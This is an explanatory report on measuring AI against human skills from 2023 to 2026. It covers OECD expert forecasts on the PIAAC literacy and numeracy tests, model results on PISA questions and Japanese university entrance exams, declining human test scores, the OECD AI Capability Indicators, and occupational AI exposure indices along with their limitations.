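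## From ratings on one test to measures of many abilities, 2023 to 2026

### The follow-up's advice for schools

The follow-up's advice on education depended on how good computers would become. The OECD suggested raising workers to Levels 4 and 5 to compete with the computers of 2021, which the experts placed at about Level 3 in literacy. Even in Finland, which did best in literacy, only 25% of workers were at those levels, and the other three-quarters were no better at reading than the computers. The share was 24% in Japan, 21% in the Netherlands and 10% in the median country.

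The OECD had another reason to aim for strong reading skills. Strong readers find it easier to learn new subjects and reason analytically, which is useful whatever computers can do.

The OECD also suggested concentrating on evaluating and reflecting on texts, the kind of reading on which the experts had rated computers lowest, at 44%. It thought this would give people an important advantage over machines and help them recognise misinformation. The second reason is stronger, because the average adult does even worse than computers on these questions, and most people would have to improve just to match the computers of 2021.

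If computers mastered the whole test, as the experts expected them to by 2026, even adults at Level 5 might not be able to compete with them. The OECD thought adults would then do much of their reading and calculating with AI, and schools might need to focus more on teaching students to use it well. Digital skills can spread quickly. In 1980 most adults would probably have failed the basic computer exercise that people must pass to take PIAAC on a screen. Literacy, by contrast, barely changed between the 1990s and the 2010s.

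But teaching people to use AI doesn't remove the need for better readers. Someone who asks a language model to summarise a contract still has to judge whether the summary is right, which takes the kind of reading most adults find hard.

Comparing people with AI can show which activities a machine could take over, but not what is worth teaching, which depends on what a society wants from its schools. *Evolving AI Capabilities and the School Curriculum* (Fuster Rabella, 2025), a paper from Elliott's own project at the OECD, instead considers three possible purposes of schooling, taken from the education theorist Gert Biesta: giving students the knowledge and skills to function in society, introducing them to its norms and traditions, and helping them become independent people. The follow-up's advice mostly serves the first purpose.

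The paper's main example is AI's effect on the teaching of writing, which it compares with the arrival of calculators in mathematics lessons. Software that can write routine letters weakens the economic reason for teaching students to write them, but the case for teaching writing to develop students' thinking remains about as strong as before. Subjects also build on one another, so dropping something AI can do may deprive students of what they need to learn something it can't. Elliott's 2017 argument about job prospects could therefore be entirely correct without settling what schools should teach.

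### Checking the forecasts for 2026

The experts' forecast of a perfect PIAAC score by 2026 should be easy to check by giving the questions to a current model and marking its answers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest substitute is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of reading, mathematics and science for 15-year-olds. In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 correctly answered 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science.

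Newer models do far better. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) tested two models from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on 14 reading and 11 mathematics questions from PISA, all multiple-choice and without images. They asked each question in 43 languages and repeated every run five times. When set to reason at length before answering, both models averaged about 96% across the languages. In English, GPT scored 97% and Claude 100%.

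| Accuracy across all 43 languages | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, average of all settings | 95% | 98% |
| Mathematics, average of all settings | 82% | 85% |
| Both subjects, most reasoning | 96% | 97% |

The mathematics averages understate what the models can do, because they include runs with little or no reasoning, some of them by a smaller Claude model. With the most reasoning, GPT got about 4% of all answers wrong. Even if all those errors were in mathematics, it would have answered about 90% of the mathematics questions correctly.

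The models had no special preparation for PISA, whereas the PIAAC experts had allowed for a year of it. The same model handled both subjects. In 2021 some of the experts doubted that one general system could do this kind of work, but one now can when the questions are written entirely in text.

The PISA questions were already public, so the models may have seen them in training. University entrance exams avoid most of this problem because their questions are new each year. As Gizchina reported in *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026), the Japanese company LifePrompt gave the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto's 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. All three beat every human applicant. On Tokyo's natural sciences exam, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550, 50 points more than the best applicant,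 with full marks in mathematics. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had scored below Tokyo's minimum passing score.

There is less evidence on how well models handle charts, maps and photographs, which many PIAAC numeracy questions use. In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) tested models on PISA questions with images and found high error rates in spatial and geometric reasoning. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) uses questions with images from Japan's national school test. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 averaged about 85% on the multiple-choice mathematics questions. Including the images improved their results substantially in science but had mixed effects in mathematics.

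Developers have released stronger models since these ones from 2025, so the results probably understate what AI could do by the end of 2026. The literacy forecast was very likely right, or close to it. The numeracy forecast was probably right for questions in text, but a perfect score on questions with pictures remains unproven. The packaged-bottles question from 2016 would be a good one to try. In 2016, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser forecast that computers would solve only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026. That figure now looks much too low.

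### Adults' and students' skills

People's skills, by contrast, stagnated or fell in most of the countries and economies that took part in both cycles of PIAAC. The OECD ran the second cycle in 2022 and 2023, testing about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, and published the first results in December 2024. ProLiteracy, an adult education organisation, noted in *US adults need stronger skills to thrive in a changing world* (2024) that more adults in the United States were at the lowest level than seven years earlier.

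The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* adds that people with similar amounts of education often have very different skills, depending on the quality of their schooling and their chances to use what they learned. This supports Elliott's doubt that more schooling of the same kind would put most adults ahead of computers.

The new data cannot reproduce Elliott's 62% exactly, because his figure covered three skills and the OECD has replaced one of the tests. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* reports that the second cycle tests "adaptive problem solving" instead of problem solving with computers.

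Future workers' reading skills have declined. The average PISA reading score fell from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, as Thomas reported for Reuters in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). Students now read at a level once expected of students a year younger. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports the lowest averages ever observed in all three subjects, although a few countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, made some gains. Bringing most workers to Level 4, which already looked unrealistic in 2017, now looks even harder.

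### Nine scales instead of one test

Elliott argued in 2017 that governments needed similar comparisons for the other skills people use at work, and he now manages a project set up to provide them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* states the project's two main questions: which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would allow most people to develop those capabilities?

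The team first extended the expert ratings by trying a large survey of experts about the PISA science test and collecting ratings on occupational tests from vocational education. It then began to use direct tests of AI systems, such as benchmarks and competitions, whose results don't depend on what kind of system an expert has in mind.

In June 2025 the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. Six of the nine scales are for mental and social abilities: language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three are for vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. An OECD technical report also describes a draft scale for consciousness, which the team left out of the release.

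A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, each scale has five levels, ordered by difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers problems that engineers have solved, such as retrieving information the way Google Search does. At level 5, AI would reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

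To assign a level, the OECD gathers test results, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and uses expert judgement where these are missing. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. If AI systems handled level 3 language tasks dependably but level 4 tasks only some of the time, the OECD would rate AI at level 3 for language. The rating describes the field as a whole, so a particular product may lack some of the abilities at that level. In the ratings the OECD completed in November 2024, AI was at level 2 or level 3 on each of the nine scales.

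These levels differ from PIAAC's proficiency levels. PIAAC shows what share of adults are at Level 3, but nobody knows what share match level 3 on the indicators' language scale. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The indicators cover far more of what people do at work than PIAAC does, but they can't show how many workers are better than AI at any of it. Being able to show this was the main attraction of Elliott's original method. The OECD now values tests such as PISA and PIAAC mainly as inspiration for new tests of AI.

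Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a way to keep the comparison with the population. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, was on the OECD's panel in 2021. They define a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share, L is the level, and B is a base that sets how much rarer success becomes from one level to the next. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The researchers choose B separately for each ability so that the scales are comparable.

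No test has sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start with results from PISA and similar tests. They ask a language model to estimate how the success rate would change in the world population, given differences in age, schooling and language. The best versions made small errors where the estimates could be compared with real results for larger groups. Those checks covered people who had taken the tests, so the estimates for everyone else are harder to verify. Current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities by this method.

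The OECD planned to update its own ratings at the beginning of 2026, start a monthly survey of experts that year, and begin developing new tests in 2027 for levels that existing tests don't cover. The ratings need regular updates because those of November 2024 predate all the models in the 2026 PISA and entrance exam results.

### Scoring occupations

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to compare AI with the requirements of about 900 occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) introduces an AI Capability Gap index, which measures how far AI falls short of an occupation's requirements across the nine domains. If a job required level 4 in social interaction and AI were at level 2, for example, AI would be two levels short in that domain. A lower total means the occupation is more exposed to AI. In 2025 the OECD had described how to derive such requirements from O*NET, the US database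 that Elliott used in 2014.

The financial trade publication Wealth Professional, in *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, reported these scores:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

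Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. If AI advanced by one level in the cognitive domains, high exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. The results therefore depend on when the OECD rated AI, and an index that used the November 2024 ratings would probably understate the exposure of these occupations in late 2026.

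A total can also hide which ability is missing. Food preparation has a much smaller gap than legal work, but a restaurant can't replace a cook with a system that can't handle food. A law firm can already give research and drafting to a language model. The OECD's paper partly addresses this by separating occupations exposed to language and reasoning systems from those exposed to robotics and machine vision.

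Other objections apply to exposure scores in general. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, warns in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that results vary widely with the method. Older measures of automation rated lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as most at risk, while recent measures of AI often give higher scores to analytical and managerial jobs. In another ILO paper, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler show that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks than the scores imply, even in occupations ranked as highly exposed. Requirements taken from an American database may therefore describe their jobs poorly.

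Exposure is also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explain only some of the variation in use between occupations. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* points out that licensing rules and local institutions also affect how jobs change.

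The OECD replies that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict automation or job losses, as Digital Watch reported in *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Employment also depends on costs, regulation and the choices of firms and societies. This is a fair defence, and Elliott made much the same one in 2017. But it means that a billing clerk can learn little from a low gap score alone about whether the job will last.

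*Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an earlier OECD study of 23 countries that used a different index of exposure to AI, found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. In occupations with high computer use, however, employment grew faster where exposure was greater. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, drew on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in reducing their workforce, and most did not expect it to in the near future. The risk appeared greater for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people working for large employers.
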